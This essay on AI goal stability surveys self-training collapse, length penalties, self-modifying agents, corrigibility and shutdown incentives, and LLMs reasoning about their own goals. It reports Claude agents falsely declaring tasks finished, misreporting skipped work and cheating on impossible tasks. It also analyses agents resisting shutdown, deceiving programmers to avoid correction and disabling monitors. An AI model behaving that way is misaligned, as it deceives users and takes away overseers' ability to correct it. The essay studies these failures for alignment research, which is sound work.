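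Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found this in small models from the Llama family. They trained models on as few as eight mathematics problems and recorded when the training reward came within 1% of its maximum. Llama3.2-3B-Instruct reached that point in 55 steps, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller model with extra mathematical training, took 302. By then, Llama had gained 10.8 percentage points on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, and Qwen had gained 29.7. Another language model judged whether the reasoning in each correct response supported its answer, and in mathematics it found much less support in Llama's responses than in Qwen's. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama was memorising answers. Llama's reward also rose almost as fast when most of the answers used to grade it were wrong.

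This isn't strong evidence of a divergent meta-objective. Memorising an answer is an object-level shortcut, and once a model has taken it, the reward puts little pressure on the reasoning in either direction. Training before reinforcement learning helped. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 43,500 problems with full worked reasoning, after which it could learn from eight problems. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions did not have this effect. Further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematics made the improvement larger, but the model could learn from so few problems only after fine-tuning on the worked reasoning.

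### When a model marks its own work

A model that checks its own answers also needs a training signal. Without reference answers, developers can reward agreement. The model answers each problem many times, and every response that matches the most common answer gets a reward of 1. This reward tracks correctness only while the most common answer is usually right.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in this way, with 32 responses per problem. With each of three training sets, the model at its best scored about twice as high on unseen competition problems as before training. On two of the sets, it matched a model trained with true answers. On the third, a harder collection of about 17,000 problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400–600 steps and then collapsed, while a model trained with true answers kept improving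 gradually. As accuracy fell, the model's answers to the same problem suddenly agreed much more often. By the end, it was writing almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem, which gets the highest possible score for consistency.

Suppose the model gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%. In a large enough sample, the wrong answer wins the vote, so training rewards it and makes it more likely to be given next time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single problem, this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is correct. Once all the responses agree, none scores above average, so learning on that problem stops.

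Self-marking can do more than make a model commit to the answers it already favoured. If it did only that, a model whose majority answer was right on 70% of problems could reach at most 70% on a single attempt. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, cite an experiment in which training on majority votes raised the accuracy of the majority answer itself, from 66.4% to 85.2% on MATH-500. Something learned on one problem must therefore have helped with others.

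Their explanation is that each training step combines many problems and changes parameters they all share. At practical batch sizes, a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it. A wrong label therefore matters only if it pushes the model in the same direction as other wrong labels. For very large batches, Wilson and colleagues show that the misdirected part of the update, relative to the update that true labels would give, approaches

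$$R_\perp \to \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of problems whose majority answer is wrong. For a single problem, $s_e$ is the typical size of the error and $s_g$ is the typical size of the correct update. The alignment $\rho_e$ measures how much the errors from different problems share a direction, and $\rho_g$ measures the same for the correct updates. If the errors share no direction, $\rho_e$ is zero and they cancel out, no matter how many labels are wrong.

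At the start of training, the errors canceled out. On problems where Qwen3-4B-Base had the right majority answer, the average alignment between correct updates was 0.022. For the errors, it was 0.0004, about what a random reward produces. Across five models, the expected update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from true labels, within the margin of error. Training also corrected some answers to problems the model never trained on. Of 66 hard problems where the base model's majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority answer after 20 steps.

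Even so, after 20 steps, training with true labels had raised the accuracy of the majority answer on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, while self-marking had raised it only to 77.2%. Errors from successive steps also tended slightly in the same direction, and they accumulated somewhat faster than random errors would. This might be an early stage of the drift that ended in collapse in Shafayat and colleagues' study, but the experiment was too short to tell.

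Rewarding confidence appears riskier than rewarding agreement. INTUITOR, which rewards confidence, produced an expected update whose cosine with the correct update was 0.90 (1 would mean the same direction), so for every unit the model moves in the right direction, it also moves almost half a unit at right angles to it. Rahman and colleagues found that rewarding the model's certainty led to collapse in every setting they tested. Majority voting, which rewards agreement, produced lasting improvement only in the models specialised in mathematics. A general Qwen model trained on science questions improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps.

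At first, agreement among the self-marking model's responses was a reasonable but imperfect estimate of correctness, and a wrong majority was only a calibration error. By the time of the collapse, the training process was selecting for agreement at the expense of correctness. Better knowledge of mathematics wouldn't have fixed this, because a lone correct response earns nothing when the others agree on a wrong answer. The meta-objective of the training process had therefore diverged from the base objective of solving problems. This doesn't imply that the collapsed model represented agreement as a goal, since it may just have acquired the habit of giving one answer.

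Shafayat and colleagues tried several remedies on DAPO. One was to stop training near the peak by checking accuracy on 1% of the problems, for which they kept the true answers. Another was to use the original model's majority votes as fixed labels, so that training could not change them. This kept the model stable and gave similar accuracy. Fixed labels resemble Lenat's protected code, although they still contain the original model's mistakes. Wilson and colleagues found that fixed labels from the base model were nearly as accurate as current votes but delivered much less of the useful update.

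The last remedy was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which prevented collapse through three passes over the data. Selecting the problems by the original model's success rate worked, and so did selecting them by how often the model agreed with itself, which requires no true answers. Problem difficulty may not be the only factor. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of a single competition, the model came to answer nearly every problem the same way on each attempt, and its accuracy held up. They suspect that with so few problems, the votes become unanimous and learning stops before the model finds the shortcut of giving one answer to all the problems.

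### Length penalties and thinking budgets

Developers can discourage long reasoning by subtracting a penalty for each token from the reward for a correct answer:

$$R=\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]-\lambda L,$$

where $L$ is the length of the response and $\lambda$ the penalty per token. This has the same form as the ideal controller's reward. It serves the user if $\lambda$ matches what a token's delay and expense are worth to that user, compared with a correct answer.

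Suppose a model that answers immediately is wrong 40% of the time, and each thousand tokens of reasoning halves that rate. If a correct answer is worth 1 to the user and each thousand tokens costs the user 0.01, the model should stop after 5,000 tokens, when it is wrong 1.25% of the time. With a training penalty of 0.06 per thousand tokens, it learns to stop after 2,000, when it is wrong 10% of the time, which leaves the user about 0.06 worse off per question. If a correct answer were worth ten times as much, the user would want 8,000 tokens, but the model can't learn this difference from a single penalty applied to all questions.

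Without a penalty for length, training favors even a tiny gain in accuracy that takes thousands more tokens. Some algorithms may also encourage length by accident. GRPO, the popular method Rahman and colleagues use, divides each response's contribution to the training update by its length. A wrong response of 500 tokens is therefore discouraged ten times as much per token as a wrong response of 5,000. This could teach a model to write more when it is likely to be wrong.

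Wilson and colleagues measured how a bias towards short responses affects training updates. They took responses from the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base and flipped some of the correctness labels. When they flipped about 20% at random, the expected update still pointed in the correct direction. When they flipped the same share by marking the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right, the expected update's cosine similarity with the correct update fell to 0.29. With 31% of labels flipped this way, the similarity was −0.13, so training would have pushed the model slightly away from correct answers. A consistent bias towards brevity therefore distorted the update far more than random errors at the same rate.

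A reward for length alone gave a cosine of −0.415. Because these updates are linear in the reward, a reward for brevity alone would have given +0.415, so brevity was a partly useful proxy for this model. It became harmful when it overrode correctness. These figures describe only the first update, and a longer run could go differently. They also concern the reward and don't show that the model had learned a preference for short answers that it would keep if the reward changed.

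A thinking budget limits how many tokens a model may use. If training cuts off a response at the limit before it reaches an answer, the response earns no reward, so the model learns to finish in time. This is sensible while the limit applies, but the model may keep the habit when the limit is higher or when its software can summarise earlier work and let it continue.

Redwood Research's April 2026 essay reports behaviour that fits this pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 often declared large tasks finished just before it filled its context window, the amount of text it can take into account. Opus 4.6 has a window five times as large, a million tokens, and tended to stop early, at around 500,000 to 700,000. The author suggests that length penalties or cut-off runs in training might be responsible, though he had no access to the training data. Stating a budget sometimes gave the model an excuse to stop,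 which suggests that the problem wasn't simply that it didn't know how much room it had. The author thinks it probably helps to set the budget higher than he would otherwise want.

### Declaring a task finished

When an agent declares a task finished, it decides to stop and reports on its work. If a person or another model grades the result, training rewards what the grader approves of. On tasks that are hard to check, an agent may score better by silently skipping a difficult part than by attempting it and visibly failing. Redwood Research calls the resulting tendency apparent-success-seeking, meaning that the AI tries to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other objectives.

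In one case, the essay's author asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that it could handle interruptions. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its report, the model described keeping the old versions as a deliberate choice for backward compatibility and didn't mention that much of the job was unfinished. A user who read only the report and the test results would have thought the work had gone well.

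In one attempted remedy, a separate AI reviewer compared the finished work with the instructions. When the reviewer pointed out a missing part, the agent sometimes replied that it had no time, although there was no time limit, or that the missing part was future work. The agent stopped despite having an accurate report, which suggests that poor calibration is not the whole explanation. It might also have given the reviewer little weight, since it responded much more readily when a human merely hinted at a problem.

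The author then added a rule that kept the agent running until it wrote a sentence confirming that it had completed the task and a checklist. The agent sometimes wrote the sentence before it had finished both. The sentence had become another proxy, because the rule could detect it but not whether the work was done. Persuasive reports also sometimes misled reviewers, and runs that cheated could look better to them while achieving less.

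The most effective approach used a planning agent that divided the work into smaller tasks, checked each result and assigned anything missing to a new agent with an empty context. This mostly solved the problem but made the work slower and more bloated. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist made performance worse overall because the agent spent too long on unproductive checks. Without one, it still skipped parts of the task. The author found no instructions that reliably struck a balance, and attempts to keep the agent from stopping too soon often made it continue too long.

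Impossible tasks are a cleaner test of stopping, because the right decision is to stop and say that the task can't be done. The essay cites Anthropic's tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, which cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks even when the instructions clearly told it not to. Earlier models had similar rates. These tests are better evidence than one user's impressions, but they don't show how often a model misreports ordinary work. The essay's author gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour he describes would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, but thought it very likely to persist where even experts struggle to judge the work.

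### Routers that learn from their own logs

Some systems also learn which model should do the reasoning. A router sends each query either to a small, fast model or to a larger one that uses more computation. Developers can train the router on logs of past queries, scoring each decision by answer quality minus a penalty for the computation used. This score measures how well a router would have handled past queries, but users may respond to the new router by sending different queries.

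A toy model shows how a router could improve on its logs while becoming more dangerous in use. It has two kinds of query, easy and high-stakes, and two levels of computation, low and high. High-stakes queries, which benefit most from extra computation, start as 1% of the traffic. Whenever the router gives them little computation, adversaries notice the weakness and send more of them. If $\alpha_t$ is the high-stakes share in round $t$, then

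$$\alpha_{t+1}=\min\{1,\ \alpha_t+\beta\Pr(\text{high-stakes and low computation})\},$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly the adversaries respond.

Suppose the system gets 5% of high-stakes queries wrong with low computation and 2% with high computation. The log records a loss of 1 for each error and an extra 0.05 for each use of high computation. Moving a high-stakes query to low computation then adds 0.03 to the expected loss from errors but removes the 0.05 for computation, so the logged loss falls by 0.02. Retraining therefore moves more and more of these queries to low computation, and their error rate rises from 2% to 5%. Once all of them receive low computation, a $\beta$ of 0.5 makes their share grow by half each round. Starting from 1%, it reaches about 58% after ten rounds. If the true loss from a high-stakes error is 100, each query moved adds an expected loss of 3 from errors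 while reducing the loss from computation by only 0.05.

In this version, the router's meta-objective has diverged from what users need. The router optimises its score perfectly, but the score is faulty because the log gives too little weight to errors on high-stakes queries. The router would make the same choice even if it knew exactly which queries were high-stakes. In another version, the log weighs errors correctly but the router mistakes some high-stakes queries for easy ones. This is poor calibration, and the feedback might correct it, since more high-stakes queries in the log give the router more examples to learn from. The loop remains dangerous if adversaries find new disguises faster than the router learns to recognise them.

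The model uses invented numbers and doesn't describe any deployed system, but its assumptions suggest some precautions. Developers could keep a sample of real traffic out of training and track errors on its high-stakes queries separately, so that a better average wouldn't hide a rise in those errors. They could update the router slowly and restore an earlier version if those errors increased. Guaranteeing a minimum amount of computation for high-stakes queries would directly address the wrongly weighted score, but it would protect only the queries that the system recognises as high-stakes.

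## Would a system able to change its goals keep them?

A system able to change its goals would usually keep them if it judged each change by its existing goals and could predict how it would act afterwards. Omohundro (2008) made the best-known version of this argument in *The basic AI drives*, claiming that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers.

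In a talk based on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gave the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning them, its future self would destroy the books it now wants to protect, so by its present goal this is one of the worst changes it could make. The agent would refuse even without any special attachment to its goals, because a future self with a different goal would do less to achieve the present one.

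The argument requires the agent to know its goals, to predict the effects of changing them, and to evaluate the resulting futures by its current utility function. Any of these conditions can fail. An agent that is mistaken about its goals may preserve the wrong ones. An agent that doesn't realise an edit will change its behaviour has no reason to avoid the edit. And an agent that evaluates each future by the goals it will have then may prefer goals that are easy to satisfy. Omohundro expected capable systems to work towards the first two conditions on their own. Because a change to a system's software can affect everything it does later, the system would study itself closely before making one, and would spell out any goals its designers had left implicit in an algorithm.

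Even an agent that meets all three conditions will sometimes change its utility function. Omohundro describes a utility function that refers to itself, by rewarding the agent for the time during which its stored utility function has the value zero. A utility function might also take up so much storage that the agent deletes parts it never expects to use. Or the agent might add a desire for revenge, even when revenge would set back its other goals, and reveal this desire to deter rivals from attacking. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality* (2020) extends this last idea to bargaining, promising and resisting blackmail. In all these cases, the agent changes its utility function because it expects the new one to serve its present goals better.

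### Three ways to value a rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) modelled the argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each step, their agent acts on the world and chooses, without restriction, the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. They compared three ways such an agent might value the future.

One of their examples is a chess program that plays through a text interface. Its designers want it to find good moves, but a bug lets it enter a command that resets its utility function so that every outcome is worth 1. Suppose it has ten games left and each win is worth 1. If it keeps its utility function, it will win six games on average. If it rewrites the function, every move will have the same value and it will win only one.

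| Agent | Evaluates results by | Expects future moves to come from | Value of keeping | Value of rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future utility function | Its present or future policy | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Its future policy | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent enters the command, because after the rewrite every game will count as a full success. The ignorant agent assumes that its present policy will keep choosing the moves no matter how it changes itself. It expects six wins either way, so it might make the change by accident. The realistic agent predicts that it would play badly after the rewrite and counts the lost games as losses, so it leaves its utility function alone.

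After a history $h_k$ of actions and observations, the realistic agent's value for an action $a_k$ is

$$Q_t^{\mathrm{re}}(h_k,a_k)=\mathbb{E}\Big[u_t(h_{k+1})+\gamma\,V_t^{\mathrm{re},\,\pi_{k+1}}(h_{k+1})\Big].$$

Here $u_t$ is the agent's present utility function, and $V$ is the value it expects from later steps. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later results. The action itself selects $\pi_{k+1}$, the policy for the next step. The ignorant agent puts its present policy in place of $\pi_{k+1}$, so its calculation leaves out the effect of the rewrite. The hedonistic agent replaces $u_t$ with the utility function it will have next.

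Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function, in the situations the agent reaches. If the present policy selected a successor that would choose badly after some possible observation, keeping the present policy would have had a higher expected value, so the present policy couldn't have been optimal. An earlier proof, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), assumed that an agent changes itself only for a strict gain, but Everitt and colleagues' proof holds however the agent breaks ties. It also allows harmless edits, such as a faster program that makes the same decisions, and designers don't have to penalise self-modification to rule out harmful ones.

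The theorem protects only the utility function. A realistic chess program might still tamper with the software that reports the results of its games, if its utility function rewards the reported results. Omohundro makes a similar point about a robot whose goal is to increase an internal count of its wins. The robot can raise the count without playing, so preserving that goal would not help its designers. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what every edit would do, which is a demanding assumption for a complicated system.

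### How small errors can grow

Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent always picks the best available action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied an agent whose choices are only close to the best. The agent can still edit itself in any way at any time, and it gains between 0 and 1 units of utility per step. Its total discounted utility is therefore at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, or 10 if $\gamma$ is 0.9. They call an agent an $\epsilon$-optimizer if the expected value of its choice is at most $\epsilon$ below the best possible.

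A small $\epsilon$ looks harmless, but discounting makes distant losses look small. If the agent's successors lose $\delta$ from step $t$ onwards, the loss counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at the first step. The first version of the agent may therefore accept any chain of successors for which $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ is no more than $\epsilon$. By step $t$, the expected loss can be as large as

$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

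If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, which is 1% of the maximum of 10, the limit on the loss rises to about 0.8 by step 21 and 2.4 by step 31. From step 45, the agent can lose all 10.

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that fails in this way. Each version selects the next one. With the numbers above, every version up to step 44 performs the best action, and every later version performs the worst. This plan loses about 0.097 when judged from the first step, which is within the tolerance, but it loses all the achievable value when judged from step 45. Heavier discounting makes the failure happen sooner. If the first agent tolerates a loss of 1% of the maximum, complete failure can come after 7 steps when $\gamma$ is 0.5 and after 459 steps when it is 0.99.

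An agent that starts out aligned can therefore drift. The first version has the right utility function and a nearly optimal policy, but it selects its successors a little carelessly, and discounting gives little weight to how badly the distant ones will act. At the start, this is a failure of competence, because the agent would choose better successors if it were better at optimising. It can become misalignment if a later version acquires a different goal, because better optimisation would then help that version pursue the wrong goal.

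Tětek and colleagues also used this model to study perfect optimizers with a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs, or too much impatience. Such an agent never selects a successor that is worse by its own standards, so its error doesn't grow and its losses stay within a fixed limit. For example, if its utility function is off by at most 0.01 per step, it loses at most 0.2 out of 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9, however long it runs. A small error in the goal may therefore do less damage over time than a small error in choosing successors.

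These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would perform this badly. Someone who cared about the future only as much as the discount factor implies would lose at most $\epsilon$. The result matters when designers care what happens later but discount the future for convenience, perhaps because long-term planning takes too much computation.

The comparison with agents that can't modify themselves is also less clear than it looks, because a fixed policy that counted steps could behave well for 44 steps and badly afterwards. The contrast therefore depends on assuming that a fixed agent's error stays below $\epsilon$ in every situation it reaches, while a self-modifying agent's error has to be that low only for its first choice. Finally, the model leaves out any human who might notice the decline and correct it.

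### Stability protects mistakes too

A trait is reflectively stable if a system that has it would preserve it when able to modify itself. The article *Utility indifference*, from the AI alignment reference site Arbital, applies a closely related idea to an off switch. The aim is a switch whose behaviour an AI would want to preserve even if it could edit itself.

The proof that the realistic agent's utility function is reflectively stable doesn't require the function to be a good one. Suppose the chess program's designers meant to reward wins but mistakenly rewarded captured pieces, and they now offer to correct the error. The program expects to capture 100 pieces in its remaining games if it keeps its goal, and 60 if it starts playing to win. It therefore counts the correction as a loss of 40 pieces, even if it fully understands what its designers wanted.

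Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Corrigibility* that such an agent may have a reason to deceive its programmers. It could pursue the goal they intended until it was powerful enough to avoid correction, then return to its own. A reflectively stable goal persists whether or not it is aligned.

An agent's goals can also become stable too early. Designers may want its utility function to improve as it learns more about human values. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will want to stop this learning if it works by changing the utility function, because the later versions will aim at the wrong things by the agent's present standards. The agent may also stop exploring, or occasionally trying actions that look inferior. Exploration usually lowers the utility the agent expects, but without it the agent may never discover that its beliefs about the world are wrong.

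### How much should a shutdown be worth?

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with outside correction. It should at least tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it should not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures or report the fault. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself and builds new agents. Corrigibility therefore has to be reflectively stable, and goal preservation makes that harder.

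They studied a small version of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, but it should not prevent or cause a press. Any new agents it builds should obey shutdown commands too. Otherwise it should pursue its normal goal.

A simple design gives the agent its normal utility if nobody presses the shutdown button, and a fixed payoff $c$ for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 from its work if it can continue, and the chance of a press is 50%. If it doesn't interfere, its expected utility is $5+0.5c$. It could also give up 1 unit of utility from its work to talk its programmers out of pressing the button, which would cut the chance of a press to 10%. Its expected utility would then be $0.9\times 9+0.1c$, or $8.1+0.1c$, so the agent will interfere if $c$ is below 7.75.

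A high payoff causes the opposite problem. Suppose that, for the same sacrifice, the agent could behave so alarmingly that the chance of a press rose to 90%. Behaving this way is worth $0.9+0.9c$, which is better than leaving the button alone if $c$ is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove that similar thresholds exist for any action that sacrifices some utility to change the chance of a press. They also warn that an agent with too high a payoff might deliberately cause harm so that its programmers shut it down.

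In the example, a payoff of 10 removes both incentives because it equals what the agent expects from its work. But if each form of manipulation sacrificed only 0.01, the safe range would run from about 9.98 to just over 10. The payoff therefore has to closely match what the agent expects from continuing, and that expectation will change as the agent learns.

Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010) had already explored making an AI indifferent to whether its overseers destroy it. One formula adjusts the payoff after someone presses the shutdown button by the difference between the best the agent could expect from its normal goal and the best it could expect from the shutdown goal. According to a LessWrong article also called *Utility indifference*, researchers now believe this version is flawed. The adjustment subtracts the shutdown utility, which could reward the agent for making things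 go badly by that measure. An agent that doesn't care whether anyone presses the button may also have no reason to maintain parts that run only during a shutdown, so it might leave them out of a successor to save effort.

Soares and colleagues consider two other remedies unsatisfactory. The first is to penalise deception, but an agent that still gains from misleading its designers would look for methods that the definition of deception misses. The second is to make the agent uncertain about its utility function, in the hope that it would treat its designers' objections as information. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that maximises people's inner satisfaction and has to learn what produces it. It would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist people who tried to stop it drugging them, because it is uncertain only about what produces satisfaction,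 not about whether satisfaction is the right goal.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) takes the opposite approach and makes shutdown the agent's goal. Such an agent would press its own off button if it could, so an escape from human control should end in a shutdown. Soares and colleagues' warning about manipulation applies directly to this design, though the paper argues that the problem is not so serious.

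### The Corrigibility Transformation

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) proposes a way to convert almost any goal into one that gives an agent no reason to resist updates. The designers first let the agent refuse, without penalty, any update sent through an official channel. Because the agent can refuse this way, it has no reason to sacrifice anything to prevent updates by other means, such as disabling a button or deceiving its overseers.

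The designers then remove the reason to refuse by changing the reward. For each action, the agent receives the long-run value that its original goal would give the action if the agent refused updates. It receives this value even if it accepts them, plus a small bonus for accepting:

$$R_C(s,a_i)=Q_G(s,a_0)+\delta\cdot\mathbf{1}[i=1].$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a_0$ is an action combined with refusing updates, and $a_1$ is the same action combined with accepting them. $Q_G$ is the predicted long-run value under the original goal $G$, and $\delta$ is the bonus. The agent must also be myopic, meaning it maximises only this immediate reward. It can still act sensibly over long periods because $Q_G$ takes later consequences into account.

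Suppose an agent expects 10 if it goes straight to a target and refuses any shutdown request, and 9 if it first makes a detour to disable the shutdown signal. The direct route carries an even chance of a request, so accepting requests there is worth only 5 under the original goal. The agent's best option is to go straight there and refuse. After the transformation, with a bonus of 0.5, the direct route is worth 10 with refusal and 10.5 with acceptance, while the detour is worth 9 or 9.5. The agent now takes the direct route and shuts down if asked. It doesn't try to provoke a request, because it earns the bonus for being willing to accept one, whether or not one arrives.

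Hudson proves that this works for any goal that places no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has. The transformed goal also leads to the same performance as the original until someone requests an update, provided that the world responds only to the agent's actions and not to its goal. Hudson thinks that when this condition fails in practice, the corrigible agent would probably benefit, because people would be more willing to cooperate with it.

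The proposal deals with self-modification partly through timing. The agent receives its reward after it chooses an action but before it carries the action out, so editing its goal can't raise that reward. It also gains nothing by replacing the transformed goal with the original one, because the prediction already assumes that the original goal will guide later steps. But by the same formula, the agent has no reason to avoid making the replacement if it loses nothing by doing so, and the replacement would remove its willingness to accept updates. Hudson also adds a penalty for creating new agents that are not corrigible. The designers must then know which actions would create such agents, and Hudson leaves a full definition of those actions to later work.

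Several other assumptions would be hard to guarantee in a trained system. The agent must be truly myopic, because an agent that had learned to care about later rewards would again have a reason to preserve its goals. Hudson argues that myopia is as reasonable a default as long-term goals but admits nobody can be certain what training produces inside a neural network. The agent must also predict well, including what would happen if it refused an update, which it will rarely do once it has learned to accept them. Every way of blocking updates other than refusal must leave the agent at least slightly worse off, or the agent may use it.

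Hudson tested the idea in a small simulated world in which agents had to cross a tile that sent a shutdown request 90% of the time. In two versions, agents trained with the transformation accepted a shutdown in 89% and 92% of runs. Agents trained in other ways, including some that earned extra reward for shutting down, accepted one in fewer than 10% of runs. Agents that had to accept every request pressed a button that disabled the requests in 63% and 80% of runs, which supports Hudson's reason for allowing free refusal.

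In a separate test, language models were much less likely to disable a monitor when their prompt described the transformed goal. This is weaker evidence, because the prompt told them outright not to disable it. Neither test let a system rewrite its own goal.

A corrigible agent may still do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop. It will also accept harmful updates as readily as helpful ones, so Hudson warns that designers must be careful about who can use the official channels and which changes those people can make.

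## Can reasoning about goals undo alignment that held before?

Reasoning about goals could undo alignment if a system behaves well only because it has never worked out what its goals are. The goal-preservation argument assumes an agent that knows its goals and judges every change by them. Seth Herd (2025) argues in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* that language models don't meet that condition. He thinks that a model able to reason through long tasks will eventually examine its own goals, and that nobody can yet predict what it will conclude.

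Herd's example is an imaginary agent called SuperClaude. It handles long problems about as well as a smart, focused person, remembers some of what it learns, and is helpful and ethical. Herd stipulates that it has no mesa-optimizer hidden in its weights, so if it becomes misaligned, the cause is its own thinking rather than a bad goal it was concealing from the start.

### From the subgoal to the goal above it

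The argument starts with a useful skill, remembering what a subtask is for. SuperClaude's user wants to know how good a product is, so the agent first sorts the reviews into real and fake. When it finishes, much later, it has to recall why it was sorting them. An agent that couldn't do this would lose its way in any long task. In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen, an alignment researcher, says he once expected language models to stay useful without having goals, which would leave no goals to be misaligned. He now thinks a system can't do research without some goal-directedness.

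After SuperClaude assesses the product, it can hand over the result or ask why it was following the user's request in the first place. Herd thinks the first is much more likely. But the request differs from the subgoals beneath it only in being labeled as the top goal, and the habit of looking one level up works just as well there. It is reasonable to assume that the agent will usually stop at the request, but much riskier to assume that it always will.

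If the agent does look for a higher-level goal, it won't find a clear one. Its developers trained it to be helpful, harmless and honest, to pursue whatever goal a prompt contains, and to solve hard problems by reasoning. All of this training shaped its weights, but none of it specified a top-level goal. The agent might conclude that its goal is to follow instructions, which would be harmless. It might also decide that "helpfulness" means acting on whatever text came earlier, in which case no human needs to be involved, or that harmlessness comes first and requires forcing people to be safe.

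Herd accepts that an agent has no reason to question a goal it understands, because an agent sent for coffee won't fetch it if it decides to do something else. But an agent that misunderstands its goal will also do badly at achieving it, so clarifying an uncertain goal is worthwhile by the agent's own standards. In Herd's argument, goal preservation therefore doesn't stop SuperClaude from reinterpreting its goal, because SuperClaude sees this as correcting a mistake about what the goal was rather than replacing it.

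To judge how likely a model is to settle on a goal its developers didn't intend, Herd prefers to list the goals that could plausibly explain its behaviour and ask whether the intended one is more likely than all the others together. He rejects the well-known argument that a model will probably end up with a bad goal because most possible goals are bad, since training doesn't pick goals at random. Suppose the intended goal has a probability of 40% and six alternatives have 10% each. The intended goal is then four times as likely as any alternative, but the model still probably has a different one. Herd says his own count doesn't look good, but admits that it is very inexact. The count also overstates the danger if some of the alternatives would lead to much the same behaviour as the intended goal.

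There is some evidence that alignment training can leave a model's values open in this way. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a Model Spec, a developer's description of how its model should behave. This training came after pretraining and before the usual alignment fine-tuning. Two models given identical fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on which spec the documents discussed, so the fine-tuning examples didn't determine the values by themselves. This supports Herd's premise, but it doesn't show that a model would change its values by thinking about them.

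### Unfamiliar situations and lasting conclusions

Reflection also changes which situations a model applies its values to. Herd gives the example of someone who is about to hand over five dollars and wonders what to do the next time, and the hundred times after that. They could go further and ask how a value would apply if they ran the world. People seldom do this because they seldom need to. A capable AI might have more reason to, and its training as a chatbot and office assistant contains almost nothing about such cases. For example, it might notice that humans are a tiny fraction of the beings it could help, and start working out how to be helpful to insects.

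Here the model imagines unfamiliar situations itself, whereas developers normally worry about it meeting them in the world. The conclusions it draws can then affect how it behaves on an ordinary task. Testing it on ordinary tasks beforehand would not reveal the problem.

An agent without memory loses a strange conclusion when the conversation ends. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching a harmful conclusion on each task. Over 5,000 tasks, an agent without memory acts on such a conclusion 0.5 times on average. If the agent instead stores the first one and follows it from then on, it has a 39% chance of storing one by the end, and more than 1,000 tasks are affected on average. These numbers are invented and assume that nothing corrects the memory, but they show why Herd gives memory so much weight. Memory hardly affects how often the agent reaches a harmful conclusion, but it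 greatly increases the damage when the agent does.

The agent might also make a conclusion permanent on purpose. An agent with several open-ended goals may realise that they compete for its time and that a later version of itself could drop any of them. It then has a reason to rank them and protect the ranking. Herd once hoped that this would stabilise the goals developers had given a system while it was still less capable than people. He now expects the agent to first work out which goals matter most, to avoid locking in the wrong ones, and this requires the inspection he is worried about.

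### A criterion for stepping back

In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) give a more exact version of Herd's second step, from ordinary subgoals to the top of the hierarchy. They describe a planning stack, a list of goals in which each one is a means to the goal above it. Lucassen had set out the idea in an earlier post of the same name, where he argued that long tasks are impossible without stepping back to reconsider the goal above. A planner that never steps back can't abandon its first idea, but stepping back constantly keeps it from getting far with any idea.

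The best time to step back, on this account, is when doing so would change what the system does next. Lucassen and colleagues call this Counterfactual Priority Change, or CPC. If $g_1$ is the top goal, $g_i$ is the goal at level $i$, and $\operatorname{best}(g_{i-1})$ is the subgoal the system would choose if it reconsidered the goal above, then the rule is

$$\text{step back from } g_i \iff \operatorname{best}(g_{i-1})\neq g_i .$$

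A system that reconsiders its plan earlier than this wastes time confirming it. If the system waits longer, it wastes time working on a plan it would have dropped after a moment's thought.

Suppose an agent that repairs programs has this stack:

1. Serve whatever the system most basically selects for.
2. Do what the user asks, within the permissions the user has set.
3. Repair the crashing program.
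4. Find the fault by reading the error log.

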